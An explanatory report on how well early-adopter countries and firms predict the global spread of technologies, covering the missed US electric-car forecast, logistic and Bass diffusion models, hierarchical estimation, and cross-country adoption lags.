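# How well early adopter countries and firms predict the global diffusion of a technology

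## What is being forecast when early adopters serve as a guide?

Early adopters are the people, firms or countries that take up a technology before most others. Forecasters often treat them as a preview of what later adopters will do. If one country went from a handful of users to nearly universal use in fifteen years, they reason that the next country will probably do much the same, only later. Forecasters recently made a prediction of this kind for electric cars, with a specific number and date.

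In July 2022, Bloomberg published an analysis of countries where battery-powered cars had passed 5 percent of new car sales. Sales tended to be slow and erratic until they reached that level, then climbed quickly. The United States had just passed 5 percent, after 18 other countries, and Bloomberg projected that if it followed their trend, a quarter of its new car sales could be electric by the end of 2025. Bloomberg expected countries to follow similar paths because most of the obstacles (too few chargers, high prices, buyers who know little about the cars) are the same everywhere. In an update a year later, carried by TechCentral, the reporter Tom Randall called technology forecasting "treacherous business" but defended the approach because the leaders' adoption curves had already occurred and so were known to be possible.

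Electric cars did not reach the forecast quarter of the US market. Cox Automotive (2026) put their share at 7.8 percent for 2025 and 5.8 percent for the last three months of that year, roughly the same as in the first half of 2022. South Korea, whose curve Bloomberg had likened to those of China and Norway, also fell behind. The International Energy Agency's *Corrigendum* (2026) to its yearly market review puts the 2025 share at 11 percent in South Korea and 53 percent in China, including plug-in hybrids. Yet over the same five years the share rose from almost zero to 41 percent in Viet Nam and from 1 to 23 percent in Thailand, though no country in Southeast Asia had passed Bloomberg's threshold when the forecast came out. The early adopters were therefore a fairly good guide to Thailand but a poor one to the United States. To say more exactly what such a forecast gets right, we need some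 definitions.

### The basic terms

Diffusion is the spread of a technology or practice among those who could use it. A leader is a country or firm that adopts a given technology early, and a follower is one that adopts it later. The same country or firm can lead in one technology and follow in another, and the inventor need not be a leader. In *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation*, the economist Griliches (1960) placed the major innovation behind hybrid corn seed in Connecticut, but seed companies began selling the seed in the Corn Belt of the Midwest because the customers were there.

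How far a technology has spread depends on what one counts. The adoption share, which economists call the extensive margin, is the percentage of people, households or firms that use the technology at all. Depth of use, or the intensive margin, is how much each adopter uses it, for example in kilowatt-hours of electricity per person. Comin and Mestieri's *The Intensive Margin of Technology Adoption* instead reserves "extensive margin" for the date at which a whole country adopts. The electric-car figures above measure neither adoption share nor depth of use, since they are shares of new sales. Cars last some ten to twelve years, according to Grübler's *Time for a Change*, so a country where half the new cars are electric can still have a mostly petrol-driven fleet.

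Two measures of time are also easy to confuse. The adoption lag is the number of years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. The follower's delay is the number of years a follower is behind a leader. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, gives an example of the second. In 1994 Viet Nam reached the number of personal computers per person that the United States had in 1980, a delay of 14 years.

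Take-off is the point at which sporadic early adoption turns into sustained growth. The threshold for it is partly a matter of choice. Bloomberg set it at 5 percent for battery cars but had to raise it to 10 percent when plug-in hybrids were included, because a single popular hybrid model could lift the share without any wider change in taste. Griliches set it at 10 percent of an area's corn acreage planted with hybrid corn. Local trials supported that choice, because the date an area passed 10 percent agreed closely with the date hybrid corn first clearly outyielded the old varieties. The ceiling is the adoption share at which growth stops, which may be well below 100 percent.

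### The S-curve and its formula

Adoption plotted against time usually forms an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow while only a few enthusiasts use the technology, speeds up as most users adopt it, and slows again when mostly holdouts remain. Fink and colleagues sort the explanations into two families. The first is that adopters differ, so a large firm with skilled staff finds the technology worth having sooner than a small one does. The second is that adopters influence each other, with every new user making the technology less risky for the next.

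The usual mathematical form is the logistic function:

Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here Y(t) is the adoption share in year t, K is the ceiling, and b is the speed, which sets how steeply the curve rises. The midpoint, m, is the year in which adoption reaches half of K. Growth is fastest at that point, and the curve is symmetrical around it. Because b is hard to interpret on its own, Grübler converts it into the time adoption takes to go from 10 to 90 percent of the ceiling, which is about 4.4 divided by b. For canals in the United States, the fitted ceiling was about 4,000 miles (the actual network peaked at 4,053), the midpoint was 1835, and the climb from 10 to 90 percent took 31 years.

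The same formula applies to the electric-car forecast. According to TechCentral, the leading countries showed that electric cars could go from 5 to 25 percent of sales in four years. With a ceiling of 100 percent, that implies a b of about 0.46 and a share of about 68 percent after another four years. But a curve with a ceiling of 50 percent fits the same two observations and reaches only 45 percent at the later date, so two early observations aren't enough to choose between the forecasts.

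In the classic application, *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) fitted logistic curves to the use of hybrid seed in American states and crop districts. The curves summarized how places differed in starting date, speed and ceiling, and Griliches explained those differences largely by profit. Hybrids outyielded ordinary corn by roughly 15 to 20 percent almost everywhere, so they added many bushels on rich land and few on poor land.

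That explanation came from outside the logistic curve. Looking back on this early work, Griliches described time in the logistic as "essentially exogenous". Adoption in the formula rises with time, and there are no terms for prices, incomes or people's reasons for buying.

### Five questions a forecast may answer

A forecast based on early adopters may be about whether later countries or firms adopt a technology at all, when they start, how fast adoption grows, where it levels off, or how deeply adopters use the technology. People who say that one country "will follow" another rarely specify which of these they mean, and a forecast can be accurate about one and wrong about another.

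The logistic formula covers only the timing, speed and ceiling of diffusion. Using it assumes that the technology will spread at all, which is often the largest assumption. Grübler recounts that nineteenth-century American inventors registered more than a thousand patents for devices to stop steam locomotives from throwing sparks and setting fire to forests and towns. None solved the problem, which went away when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. The formula also omits depth of use. Fink and colleagues report earlier research in which national technology levels typically stopped following a logistic path once the measure included depth. Electricity use per person, for example, can keep rising long after every house has a connection.

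The ordinary passenger car shows how the answers come apart. The United States began to adopt cars rapidly around 1910, Britain around 1930 and Japan only in the 1950s. Anyone who took America as the guide would have been right that the other two would adopt. On speed the guide would have misled somewhat, because later starters generally went through the process faster. On the ceiling it would have misled badly: when Grübler wrote, in the mid-1990s, the United States had almost 600 cars per thousand people, Britain about 400 and Japan about 300. Grübler asked outright whether America was a likely guide to mass car ownership around the world and answered no, on the ground that Americans had been unusually mobile before the car and had then spent decades building suburbs and habits around it. (Cars per thousand people also mixes adoption share with depth of use, since a family with three cars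 counts three times.)

Grübler's answer is open to question. Dargay, Gately and Sommer (2007), in *Vehicle Ownership and Income Growth, Worldwide*, described the literature as divided on whether poorer countries would ever reach rich-country levels, and built a model in which each country's ceiling depends on its urbanisation and population density. Grübler expected lower demand in China than most forecasters did. But car ownership there grew much faster than predicted, on a path closer to the early American one than to those of Europe or Japan, according to estimates by the researchers Linn and Shen reported in the magazine *Resources*. This fast early growth does not show where ownership will level off.

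### Why followers might repeat the path, and why they might not

The first reason to expect others to follow early adopters is price. Leaders buy while the technology is expensive, and their purchases pay for the factories that make it cheaper for everyone else. The IEA's *Global EV Outlook 2026* (2026) attributes much of the recent growth in emerging markets to affordable Chinese imports; in Thailand, electric cars have cost about as much as conventional ones for two years. A Thai buyer in 2025 therefore faced a quite different offer from a Norwegian buyer in 2013. Falling prices make followers likely to adopt, but they also make followers' adoption curves steeper than the leader's, so they are better evidence that others will follow than that they will follow at the same pace.

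Followers can also learn from leaders' experience. In Griliches's corn data, seed companies entered a district more easily when they already served a neighbouring one, and farmers were convinced sooner where the gain was large enough to see. Linn and Shen estimate that in Chinese cities between 2005 and 2017, a 1 percent rise in income brought a 2.5 percent rise in new vehicle sales, so a country that grows richer should move towards the purchases of countries that were rich before it. Once a standard has won out, as happened with railway gauge, each further user strengthens it and latecomers can skip the period of competing designs, though the standard they adopt may not be the best one.

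Time alone, however, does not remove some differences between early and late adopters. Hybrid corn reached nearly all the acreage of the Corn Belt by 1959 but levelled off at 30 to 60 percent in the western parts of Nebraska, Kansas and South Dakota, where yields were so low and variable that the seed was profitable only on better or irrigated land. Farmers without such land had seen the leaders' results but had no reason to copy them. Southern farmers adopted late because breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South began to appear only in the mid-1940s. Missing infrastructure can delay adoption in a similar way, since a car, for example, is of limited use without roads, filling stations and repair shops.

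A change in policy can push a follower off the path at any point. Bloomberg's own article noted that every country past the threshold had incentives and pollution standards, so the 18 curves described subsidised and regulated markets. The projection for the United States therefore rested on the unstated assumption that such support would continue, which failed when the federal incentives ended in October 2025. The loss of incentives does not explain the whole miss, however. Cox Automotive puts the electric share at 8.1 percent for 2024, when the incentives were still in place and the country was some three years past take-off. TechCentral's version of the 2023 update had already observed that American sales had not quite matched the trajectory of other countries, and mentioned long driving distances and a preference for pickup trucks, which need very large batteries.

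Rival technologies are harder to foresee. By the third quarter of 2026, only about 6.4 percent of new American vehicles were fully electric, but Cox Automotive's *EV Sales in the U.S. Continue to Rise* (2026) puts the share at nearly 25 percent when conventional and plug-in hybrids are included. Hybrids evidently suited many buyers. In poorer countries the rival may be the electric scooter, which the IEA considers attractive where few people own cars. A follower may also leapfrog, adopting a newer technology without first using the older one that leaders used. A country that set out to copy America's canals in 1851, when the network was at its longest, would have been adopting a technology that railways were about to displace.

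### Early adopters as people, firms and countries

The phrase "early adopter" comes from research on individuals. The sociologist Everett Rogers divided adopters into five groups by the order in which they take up an innovation. JoVE's *Diffusion of Innovation* gives innovators as the first 2.5 percent, early adopters as the next 13.5, the early majority and the late majority as 34 each, and laggards as the last 16. Marketing Dictionary's *Adopter Categories* reports wide disagreement about the exact portions and notes that they are percentages of the people who eventually adopt, not of everyone in the market. A product that never reaches more than a tenth of households still has an early majority and laggards. Nobody can therefore place a person in a category with certainty until diffusion is over, and the presence of enthusiastic early adopters doesn't show how many people will eventually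 adopt.

Rogers also used the term "unit of adoption" for whoever decides whether to adopt. According to TechTarget, this may be an individual, a household, an organisation or a larger social system. For one person buying a first smartphone, adoption is more or less a yes or a no, but a firm can adopt a technology in only one department. Even the Iowa farmers, whose farms were small firms of a kind, almost never planted all their corn land with hybrid seed on the first try, so the share of farms using the seed was well above the share of corn land planted with it.

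A country becomes a leader mostly because enough people or firms inside it have chosen to adopt a technology, and its average may hide large differences among them. Randall (2023), in *Electric vehicles have gone from 2% to 22% of new car sales*, used California as the leader for the rest of the United States, judged the country to be three years behind and suggested that 25% of its sales could be electric by 2026. Few leaders have as much in common with their followers as California, which shared a currency, a federal government and many car models with the rest of the country. Even so, the national share in the third quarter of 2026 was only about one-fourth of the suggested level.

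The reasons some people adopt early also differ from the reasons some regions do. Sociologists before Griliches had explained which farmers adopted first by personality, education and social standing. Griliches tested similar measures, such as indexes of living standards, and found that they did not explain why adoption was faster in some states than in others. He suggested that such traits vary a good deal between neighbours but largely average out across regions. The remaining explanation was how profitable the seed was. He acknowledged that the two explanations are hard to separate where poor people farm poor land, but they were easier to separate on the western edge of the Corn Belt, where farmers were not especially poor and still adopted slowly.

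## How is a leading country's adoption curve turned into a forecast for others?

Forecasters can copy the leading country's whole curve with a delay, copy only the coefficients that describe its pace, or estimate the curves of many countries together. Copying the whole curve needs the least data but relies most on the countries being alike. With all three methods, the hardest part to get right is the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops rising.

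### Shifting the curve by a fixed delay

The simplest procedure begins by fitting a logistic curve to the leader's adoption shares, which gives the leader's ceiling K, speed b and midpoint m. The forecaster then needs the follower's delay, d. If the follower has already begun to adopt, the forecaster can measure d at a share that both countries have passed, say 10 percent. If it has not, the forecaster has to guess d, perhaps from the follower's delay on earlier technologies. Adding d to the leader's midpoint gives the follower's curve:

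Y(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m − d)))

Suppose the leader's curve has a ceiling of 90 percent, a speed of 0.4 and a midpoint in 2000, and the forecaster assumes the follower will follow the same curve 8 years later. The follower's midpoint is then 2008, and the forecast for 2015 is 90 / (1 + e^(−0.4 × 7)), or about 85 percent. The table shows the outcome if the forecast is right and if one of its assumptions is wrong.

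| The follower's true curve | Share in 2015 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| As forecast (delay 8 years, speed 0.4, ceiling 90%) | 85% | 90% |
| Delay of 12 years | 69% | 90% |
| Speed of 0.25, midpoint still 2008 | 77% | 90% |
| Ceiling of 50% | 47% | 50% |

With the wrong delay, the forecast is off by 16 percentage points in 2015 but by less than a tenth of a point in 2030, because by then both curves have nearly reached 90 percent. With the wrong ceiling, it is off by 38 points in 2015 and 40 in 2030. An error in the delay therefore matters a great deal when planning for a particular year, but hardly at all when predicting whether nearly everyone will eventually have the technology.

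A difference in speed causes a further problem because the delay then changes as adoption rises. The slower follower in the table is about 5 years behind the leader at a share of 10 percent, 8 years behind at the midpoint and 11 years behind at 80 percent. A forecaster who measured the delay at 10 percent, when the first usable data came in, would predict a share of 88 percent for 2015 instead of 77 percent.

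Shifting the leader's curve later in time works as a forecast if the follower will adopt at the same speed and level off at the same ceiling. Hybrid corn adoption had different ceilings in the central Corn Belt and western Kansas, so shifting the Corn Belt's curve could not have reproduced the Kansas curve, however well the delay was measured.

### Why early data fix the ceiling so poorly

An obvious remedy is to take the ceiling from the follower's own first years of adoption. This rarely works, for a reason that lies in the equation behind the logistic curve:

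dY/dt = bY(1 − Y/K)

While Y is small compared with K, the term in brackets is almost 1 and growth is nearly exponential, whatever the ceiling. Early observations therefore help to estimate the speed but provide almost no information about the ceiling, as Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues explain in *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021). The follower in the example, with a ceiling of 90 percent, would have shares of 1.6, 3.5 and 7.5 percent in 1998, 2000 and 2002. A country with a ceiling of 50 percent and a midpoint about a year and a half earlier would have 1.6, 3.4 and 7.0 percent. These differences are too small for an ordinary survey to detect, but in 2015 the shares would be 85 and 48 percent.

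Knowing the speed of adoption in advance helps somewhat in estimating the ceiling, which is an argument for borrowing the speed from a leading country. Sandberg and colleagues simulated five noisy observations from the first half of a logistic curve with a true ceiling of 1, estimated the ceiling from them, and repeated this 500 times. The average estimate was 0.88 when they left the speed unknown and 1.04 when they supplied it, though the individual estimates scattered slightly more when they supplied it. The test was also fairly easy, because they allowed only ceilings between 0 and 2, a range centred on the right answer.

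Real adoption also may not follow a logistic curve. Sandberg and colleagues modeled a contagion in which a tenth of the population differed from the rest in immunity and incubation time. Two versions of the model with very different settings produced the same case numbers for 18 days, then diverged sharply. In the same way, if the first tenth of a technology's users are enthusiasts who behave unlike everyone else, their purchases can't be used to predict where adoption among everyone else will level off.

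The resulting errors tend to be underestimates. According to the review *Forecasting* (2020), fitting programs make the curve level off as early and as low as the procedure allows. *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models* found that, as later observations were added for twelve innovations, the estimated ceiling on adoption rose by about 5 percent for each 10 percent rise in the number of adopters. In simulations under realistic conditions, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low even when the model was correct.

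Practitioners therefore often take the ceiling from outside the adoption data. In *The Bass Model*, Lilien, Rangaswamy and De Bruyn recommend sources such as a survey of long-term purchase intentions. These surveys are biased in the opposite direction, because people say they will buy more than they do, as Vartanova, Selling and colleagues (2026) note in their review of pre-launch forecasting in *Predicting consumer-technology ownership without a diffusion history*.

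### Carrying over the leader's Bass coefficients

If the ceiling has to come from elsewhere, it makes sense to borrow only the leader's pace. Marketing researchers usually do this with a model that Frank Bass published in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969) and tested on eleven household products. The Bass model separates two reasons for adopting. Let F(t) be the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted by time t. Someone who will eventually adopt but has not yet done so adopts in the next short period at the rate

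p + qF(t)

The coefficient of innovation, p, is the part of that rate that does not depend on how many others have adopted; it covers advertising, news and people's own judgement. The coefficient of imitation, q, sets how strongly previous adopters raise the rate. Bass and many later researchers took q to mean word of mouth, but Peres, Muller and Mahajan (2010), in *Innovation diffusion and new product growth models*, argue that it also covers status and the growing usefulness of things like fax machines as more people own them. Multiplying the rate by the fraction of people still to adopt gives the growth of F:

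dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The adoption share is K × F(t), where K is again the ceiling (marketing papers usually write m for the number of eventual adopters). If p is zero, the model reduces to the logistic curve with speed q. If q is larger than p, the number of new adopters per year rises to a peak and then falls. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) puts the peak at ln(q/p)/(p + q) years after launch. If p is larger than q, as with a blockbuster film, sales are highest at the start.

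A forecaster estimates p and q from the leader's history, sets the launch year and the ceiling from the follower's own circumstances, and runs the equation forward. A poor country can therefore have a much lower ceiling than the leader, which the fixed shift does not allow. The forecaster still assumes that people in both countries respond to advertising, and to each other, in much the same way.

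That assumption can fail even between neighbours. Gatignon, Eliashberg and Robertson (1989), in *Modeling Multinational Diffusion Patterns*, fitted the model to six household products in 14 European countries, using data from 1965 to 1980. For colour television they estimated p at 0.03 and q at 0.19 in West Germany, against 0.05 and 0.47 in Austria. With these values, sales peak more than eight years after launch in West Germany and just over four in Austria. A forecast for Austria based on the German coefficients would have 21 percent of eventual buyers owning a set after five years, while the Austrian coefficients give 55 percent. Some of this gap may be noise, since estimates from short data series are unstable, as Gatignon and colleagues warn.

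Their solution was to let p and q vary with measured traits of each country. They chose cosmopolitanism (foreign mail, telegrams, travel and visitors, plus telephones), mobility (car ownership and mileage) and the share of women in the labour force. For each product they estimated how the coefficients depended on these traits across all the countries, so that a forecaster could insert a follower's traits and obtain its p and q before launch. For colour television,

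p = 0.029 + 0.061 × cosmopolitanism − 0.004 × women in the labour force

with each trait measured relative to the average country. Sweden, the most cosmopolitan of the 14, gets a p of about 0.12 and Portugal, the least, about 0.008. Portugal is the kind of country the method was for, since its own data had produced usable estimates for only one of the six products.

More cosmopolitan countries had a higher p for all six products. Mobility was a less dependable predictor, because it went with stronger imitation for dishwashers, lawnmowers and car radios but weaker imitation for freezers and colour televisions. Gatignon and colleagues offer explanations for the exceptions, such as the early popularity of freezers in the countryside, but only after the fact. Someone forecasting a seventh product would not know which way to adjust for mobility.

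Forecasters can also adjust for the follower's later start. In most of the studies that Peres and colleagues reviewed, countries that introduced a product later adopted it faster. Studies recounted in *Multinational Diffusion Models* attributed this to consumers learning from the leader's adopters, and found that the effect depended on how similar the two countries were in culture and economy. One way to include it is to add the leader's adoption to the follower's equation:

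dF₁/dt = (p₁ + q₁F₁ + δF₂)(1 − F₁)

Here country 1 is the follower, country 2 is the leader, and δ measures how much adoption abroad encourages adoption at home. In a more general version of the Bass model, the adoption rate also rises when the price falls.

These adjustments don't address whether the follower will adopt the technology at all. Coefficients almost always come from products that succeeded, so applying them to a new product gives a favourable forecast. Lilien and colleagues call this success bias and advise forecasters to include a probability of failure, though they admit that little is known about the sales of products that failed. The choice of which product or country to copy is also partly subjective, and Vartanova and colleagues list the lack of clear criteria among the method's persistent weaknesses.

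### Estimating all countries together

Joint estimation avoids the need to choose a single leading country. It uses a hierarchical model, which treats each country's coefficients as drawn from a common distribution and estimates both the distribution and each country's place in it from all the data. In the Bayesian version, which most forecasters use, each country's estimate starts at the group average and then moves away from it based on that country's own data.

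Suppose that adoption speeds average 0.4 across countries with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a follower's first few observations give an estimate of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.2. If both are normally distributed, the model weights each figure by one over the square of its standard deviation or standard error. The group average then gets four times the weight of the follower's own data, and the combined estimate is 0.44. If later observations still give 0.6 but the standard error has shrunk to 0.05, the combined estimate rises to 0.56. The group average therefore strongly influences the estimate for a country with little data, but has little effect once the country has a long record.

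Researchers first pooled data across products rather than countries. Sultan, Farley and Lehmann (1990), in *A Meta-analysis of Applications of Diffusion Models*, combined 213 earlier applications with new data to estimate coefficients for a new situation, and *New Models from Old* fitted a hierarchical Bass model to sales of dissimilar products. *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) draws many sets of coefficients from the starting distribution and simulates each forward with random noise, producing a range of possible paths instead of a single curve. Other models add levels between the country and the world. The Family Planning Estimation Tool, described in *Bayesian Statistical Modeling in Action for Estimation and Forecasting* (2025), groups countries into subclusters and clusters, so estimates for a country with few surveys can draw on data from similar countries as well as from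 the whole world. The United Nations' fertility projections also use a hierarchical model.

Joint estimation can also show which past data best predict adoption. *Investigating New Product Diffusion Across Products and Countries* covered six products in 31 countries, including China, India and Brazil. The same product's record in other countries better predicted p and q, and so the speed of adoption, while other products' records in the same country better predicted the ceiling, or how far adoption would go. A forecaster would therefore take the speed from the leading country and the ceiling from the follower's own history with comparable products. The choice of ceiling matters because the average was 17 percent in developing countries and 52 percent in developed ones. Developing countries also took about three years longer to reach peak sales, even though later launches were associated with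 faster adoption, other things equal.

Hoffreumon and Labhard (2022) later applied this approach to more recent technologies in *Cross-country cross-technology digitalisation*, a European Central Bank working paper that uses surveys from 30 countries between 2005 and 2020. They count 14 digital technologies, although their tables list 13: eight that households use, such as internet banking and social networks, and five that businesses use, such as broadband and software for managing customer relations. Each technology in each country has its own logistic curve, with an extra parameter that allows the curve to be lopsided. The curve's speed and timing are each the sum of a country term and a technology term. Its ceiling also combines a country term and a technology term, in a form that keeps it between 0 and 100 percent. For a new technology, they start by assuming a speed close to that of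 the others but assume almost nothing about timing, since when people took up email has no bearing on when they will take up something else.

Countries differed most in timing. For household technologies, the country terms ranged from 3.4 years early in Iceland to 3.0 years late in Mexico. Ceilings differed less, though smaller and more northern countries tended to have higher ones. Hoffreumon and Labhard judged speeds to be relatively similar, but the margins around those estimates were wide. If this is right, shifting the leading country's curve by a fixed delay is a crude but reasonable approximation for digital technologies among mostly rich countries. Developing countries had much lower ceilings in the 31-country comparison, which is a reason not to extend the approximation to them.

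Hoffreumon and Labhard found that later adopters of business technologies did not adopt them faster, which conflicts with the usual result for consumer goods. A possible explanation is that households in a follower country can buy a better and cheaper television than the leader's households did, but a firm that installs management software still has to reorganise its work around it, which may take as long in 2015 as it did in 2005. Hoffreumon and Labhard do not test this explanation, though they suggest that business technologies had spread less completely because they are complex. A forecaster who routinely steepens every follower's curve would overestimate how fast these technologies spread.

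The model was tested by hiding the last one to five years of data and checking where the actual outcomes fell within its forecast ranges. If the ranges were right, outcomes would be spread evenly across them. The spread was close to even one year ahead and less so at longer horizons. Too many outcomes fell near the top of the ranges, so the forecasts were too low. Combining household and business data reduced this bias but did not remove it. The model did best on technologies with only one to four years of data, for which its ranges for the following year were close to right. These checks do not give an average error in percentage points.

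The estimated ceiling for internet calling was clearly wrong, because it was higher than the ceiling for internet use, which calling requires. Hoffreumon and Labhard suspect that the pandemic led to the error by causing a late surge in calls, which was fitted as the steep middle of the curve. Using other countries' data does little to correct for a shock that hits all of them in the same year.

The model also gives each country one timing term for all household technologies and another for all business technologies. Hoffreumon and Labhard describe the two country rankings as broadly similar, but they estimate that Norway was 2.6 years early for households and 1.9 years late for businesses. A forecast that used the timing of Norwegian households to predict when Norwegian firms would adopt would have been more than four years too early.

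Pooling also assumes that the follower is similar to the countries in the group. The less data a country has, the more its forecast depends on that assumption, and the countries with the least data are often the poorest and the least like the rest. If a low-income country were added to a sample of mostly rich countries, its forecast would start with an adoption ceiling close to a rich country's, and its own first years of data would do little to correct it.

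## Do the same countries lead each time, and how far behind are the rest?

Economists using records that go back two centuries have found that countries take up new technologies in a fairly stable order, especially between rich and poor countries. The intervals between them, however, have ranged from a few years to most of a century. A forecaster who copies a leader's curve has to choose a leader and estimate the follower's delay, and both tasks would be easier if the order and the intervals were the same for every technology.

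### How stable is the order?

*Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) compared about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries and found that countries' rankings were very highly correlated across technologies. *Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) describes related work that measures how many years each country lagged behind the United States. In 1990, for example, Uruguay produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a lag of 41 years. Countries with long lags in one technology usually had long lags in others. Lags for telephones in 1970 had a correlation of 0.81 with lags for the internet in 2002, and of 0.93 with lags for cars in 1990. The correlation between lags for air cargo and tractors was lower, at 0.51.

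Much of this regularity comes from income, since countries far behind in technology were mostly far behind in income per person too. The order is harder to predict among countries that are all fairly rich. Comin and Hobijn (2003), in *Cross-Country Technology Adoption*, studied 25 technologies in 23 industrial economies and still found that the richer ones tended to adopt first and the others partly caught up. For telephones, televisions and cars, the correlation between use and income was at times around 0.8. For most technologies, the correlation weakened as they matured. Two steel-making processes were exceptions from the start, because the less rich countries used them more heavily early on. They came from Germany in 1867 and Austria in 1950, and neither country was the leading economy at the time.

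Countries that used an older technology heavily also tended to use its successor heavily, with steel again the exception. This pattern held even after Comin and Hobijn allowed for income, schooling, openness to trade and political institutions. Economists once expected the opposite because they thought countries with a lot of old equipment, and workers trained to use it, would be slow to replace it, letting others leapfrog them.

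Germany after 1945 is a useful test of whether countries that rebuild adopt the latest technology, because the war had destroyed much of its old equipment. Its merchant fleet grew by 1,471 percent between 1949 and 1960, compared with 105 percent in three Scandinavian countries, so most of its ships were new. Yet its share of motor ships ended up no larger than the Scandinavians' share, and its steel industry relied more on the old Bessemer process than the rest of Europe did. New investment evidently went into familiar technologies as well as the latest ones.

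Part of a country's technological lead is specific to a sector. Comin and Mestieri describe a study that scored countries on farming, industry, transport, communications and military technology at several dates over the past 3,000 years. The estimated carry-over within a sector from one date to the next was 0.40, and it fell only to 0.29 after the researchers removed everything that affected all of a country's sectors alike. For forecasting, a country that led in the same field is therefore a better guide than one that leads in general. The gap between Norway's early households and late firms, in the European data described earlier, also supports this.

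### Inferring an arrival date from a curve

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) gives the best-known estimate of how long countries take to adopt a technology. Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, it estimates an average lag of 45 years between invention and adoption. Most countries have no record of their first telephone or tractor, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the lags from the shape of the curve that each country's use of a technology follows over time.

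The curve is not the logistic, which fits badly once the data include depth of use. In simplified form it is

ln(use) = height + trend + c × ln(t − τ − D)

where t is the year, τ is the year of invention and D is the adoption lag. The expression in brackets is thus the number of years since the technology arrived. Its logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, and the growth it adds in any year is c divided by the years since arrival.

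Suppose that c is 1 and a technology was invented in 1900. In 1950, one country's use of it is growing 10 percentage points a year faster than income and the general trend would explain. That country must have had the technology for about ten years, so it arrived around 1940, a lag of about 40 years. A neighbour whose use is growing only 2.5 points a year faster than explained must have had it for about 40 years, so the slower-growing country adopted earlier, with a lag of about 10 years.

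Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, used the height of the curve as well. A longer lag moves the curve to the right and shallower use moves it down, so they could in principle estimate both from a single series. They first estimated the trend and the curvature, c, from the countries with the longest records, usually the United States, Britain and France. They then held those values fixed and looked for the lag and height that best fitted each country's data, allowing for income and general changes in productivity. Their measure of depth compares the height of a country's curve with the average for 17 "Western" countries, including Japan.

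The method assumes that a technology's curve has the same curvature in every country. When Comin and Mestieri let the curvature differ between countries, they could not reject a common value in 94 percent of cases, and the new lags correlated above 0.9 with the old ones. This is reassuring, but tests on short, noisy series would rarely reject a common value even if curvatures did differ.

Late records are a more serious problem. If a country's records begin after the curve has straightened out, almost any arrival date fits them equally well. Bell invented the telephone in 1876, but most countries published no figures on their networks until about 1900. Comin and Mestieri therefore discarded estimates that were too imprecise or that placed a technology's arrival well before its invention, and kept the remaining 65 percent.

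### Shorter lags, wider gaps in depth

Across 25 technologies and 139 countries, Comin and Mestieri found a mean lag of 42 years between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. Lags fell everywhere, but faster outside the West. On their fitted trend lines, a technology invented in 1820 took about 37 years to reach a Western country and 79 years to reach a non-Western one. For a technology invented in 1980, the figures are about 11 and 14 years, so the gap shrank from about four decades to a few years.

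The gap in depth of use, by contrast, widened. On the same kind of trend line, depth outside the West was about 55 percent of the Western level for a technology invented in 1820 and about 25 percent for one invented in 1980. Comin and Mestieri acknowledge that the data could also reflect a single drop around 1860, although a steady decline fits better. They estimate that the gap was especially wide for cars, tractors and harvesters.

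This divergence in depth is compatible with the finding by Comin and colleagues that countries converge by about 4 percent a year within a typical technology. A follower can be catching up on every technology it has and still have a wider final gap with each new one. The gap in telephones, for example, narrows as the years pass, but the gap that eventually remains is larger than it was for spindles.

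These trends mean that leaders are now a better guide to when a technology will arrive in other countries than to how much those countries will use it. Comin and Mestieri calculate that changes in arrival lags and in the amount of use together account for about three-quarters of the growth in the income gap between Western and other countries from 1820 to 2000.

### The 2026 estimates

Fink and colleagues repeated the exercise for the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, and added solar and wind power, electric cars and three generations of mobile network. Across 31 technologies and 139 countries, the mean lag is 41 years, almost the same as before. The lag varies widely between technologies, as a selection of the estimates shows.

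| Technology and year of invention | Mean lag in years | Lag for an early and a late country | Countries with a usable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone, 1876 | 51 | 1 and 92 | 49 of 139 |
| Electricity, 1882 | 49 | 19 and 71 | 73 of 118 |
| Cars, 1885 | 39 | 12 and 66 | 60 of 121 |
| Mobile phones, 1973 | 14 | 11 and 19 | 71 of 73 |
| Internet, 1983 | 6 | 1 and 9 | 43 of 45 |
| 4G networks, 2009 | 2 | −1 and 4 | 32 of 54 |

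The early country in the table is a tenth of the way down the order of adoption, and the late one is nine-tenths of the way down. The gap between them is more useful to a forecaster than the mean lag, which also includes the years before any country had adopted. The gap was 52 years for electricity and 8 years for mobile phones. A forecaster who expected the same gap for mobile phones as for electricity would have predicted that late countries would get them more than four decades later than they did.

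The short lags need some caution because the method can misdate a technology's arrival by several years, which is how 4G ends up with an impossible lag of minus one year. An error of that size hardly matters for electricity, but it can be larger than the whole lag for a recent network. The averages also leave out countries that have not yet adopted a technology, which makes recent technologies look somewhat faster than they are. Older technologies have missing data, and the telephone figure comes from only about a third of the countries in the sample. Overall, 57 percent of the estimates passed the tests for plausibility and precision.

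### What knowing the usual leader is worth

Fink and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in lags depends on the country and how much on the technology. They gave each country a fixed number of years to add or subtract, did the same for each technology, and checked how closely the results matched the estimated lags. Country alone explained 28 percent of the variation, technology alone 58 percent, and both together 72 percent. (Their text attributes the remaining 28 percent to overlap between country and technology, but their table shows that it is simply unexplained.)

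These shares are easier to interpret in years. The lags have a standard deviation of about 35 years, so someone who guessed 41 years every time would typically be off by about that much. Knowing only the country would reduce the typical error only slightly, to about 30 years, compared with 23 for knowing only the technology and 19 for knowing both.

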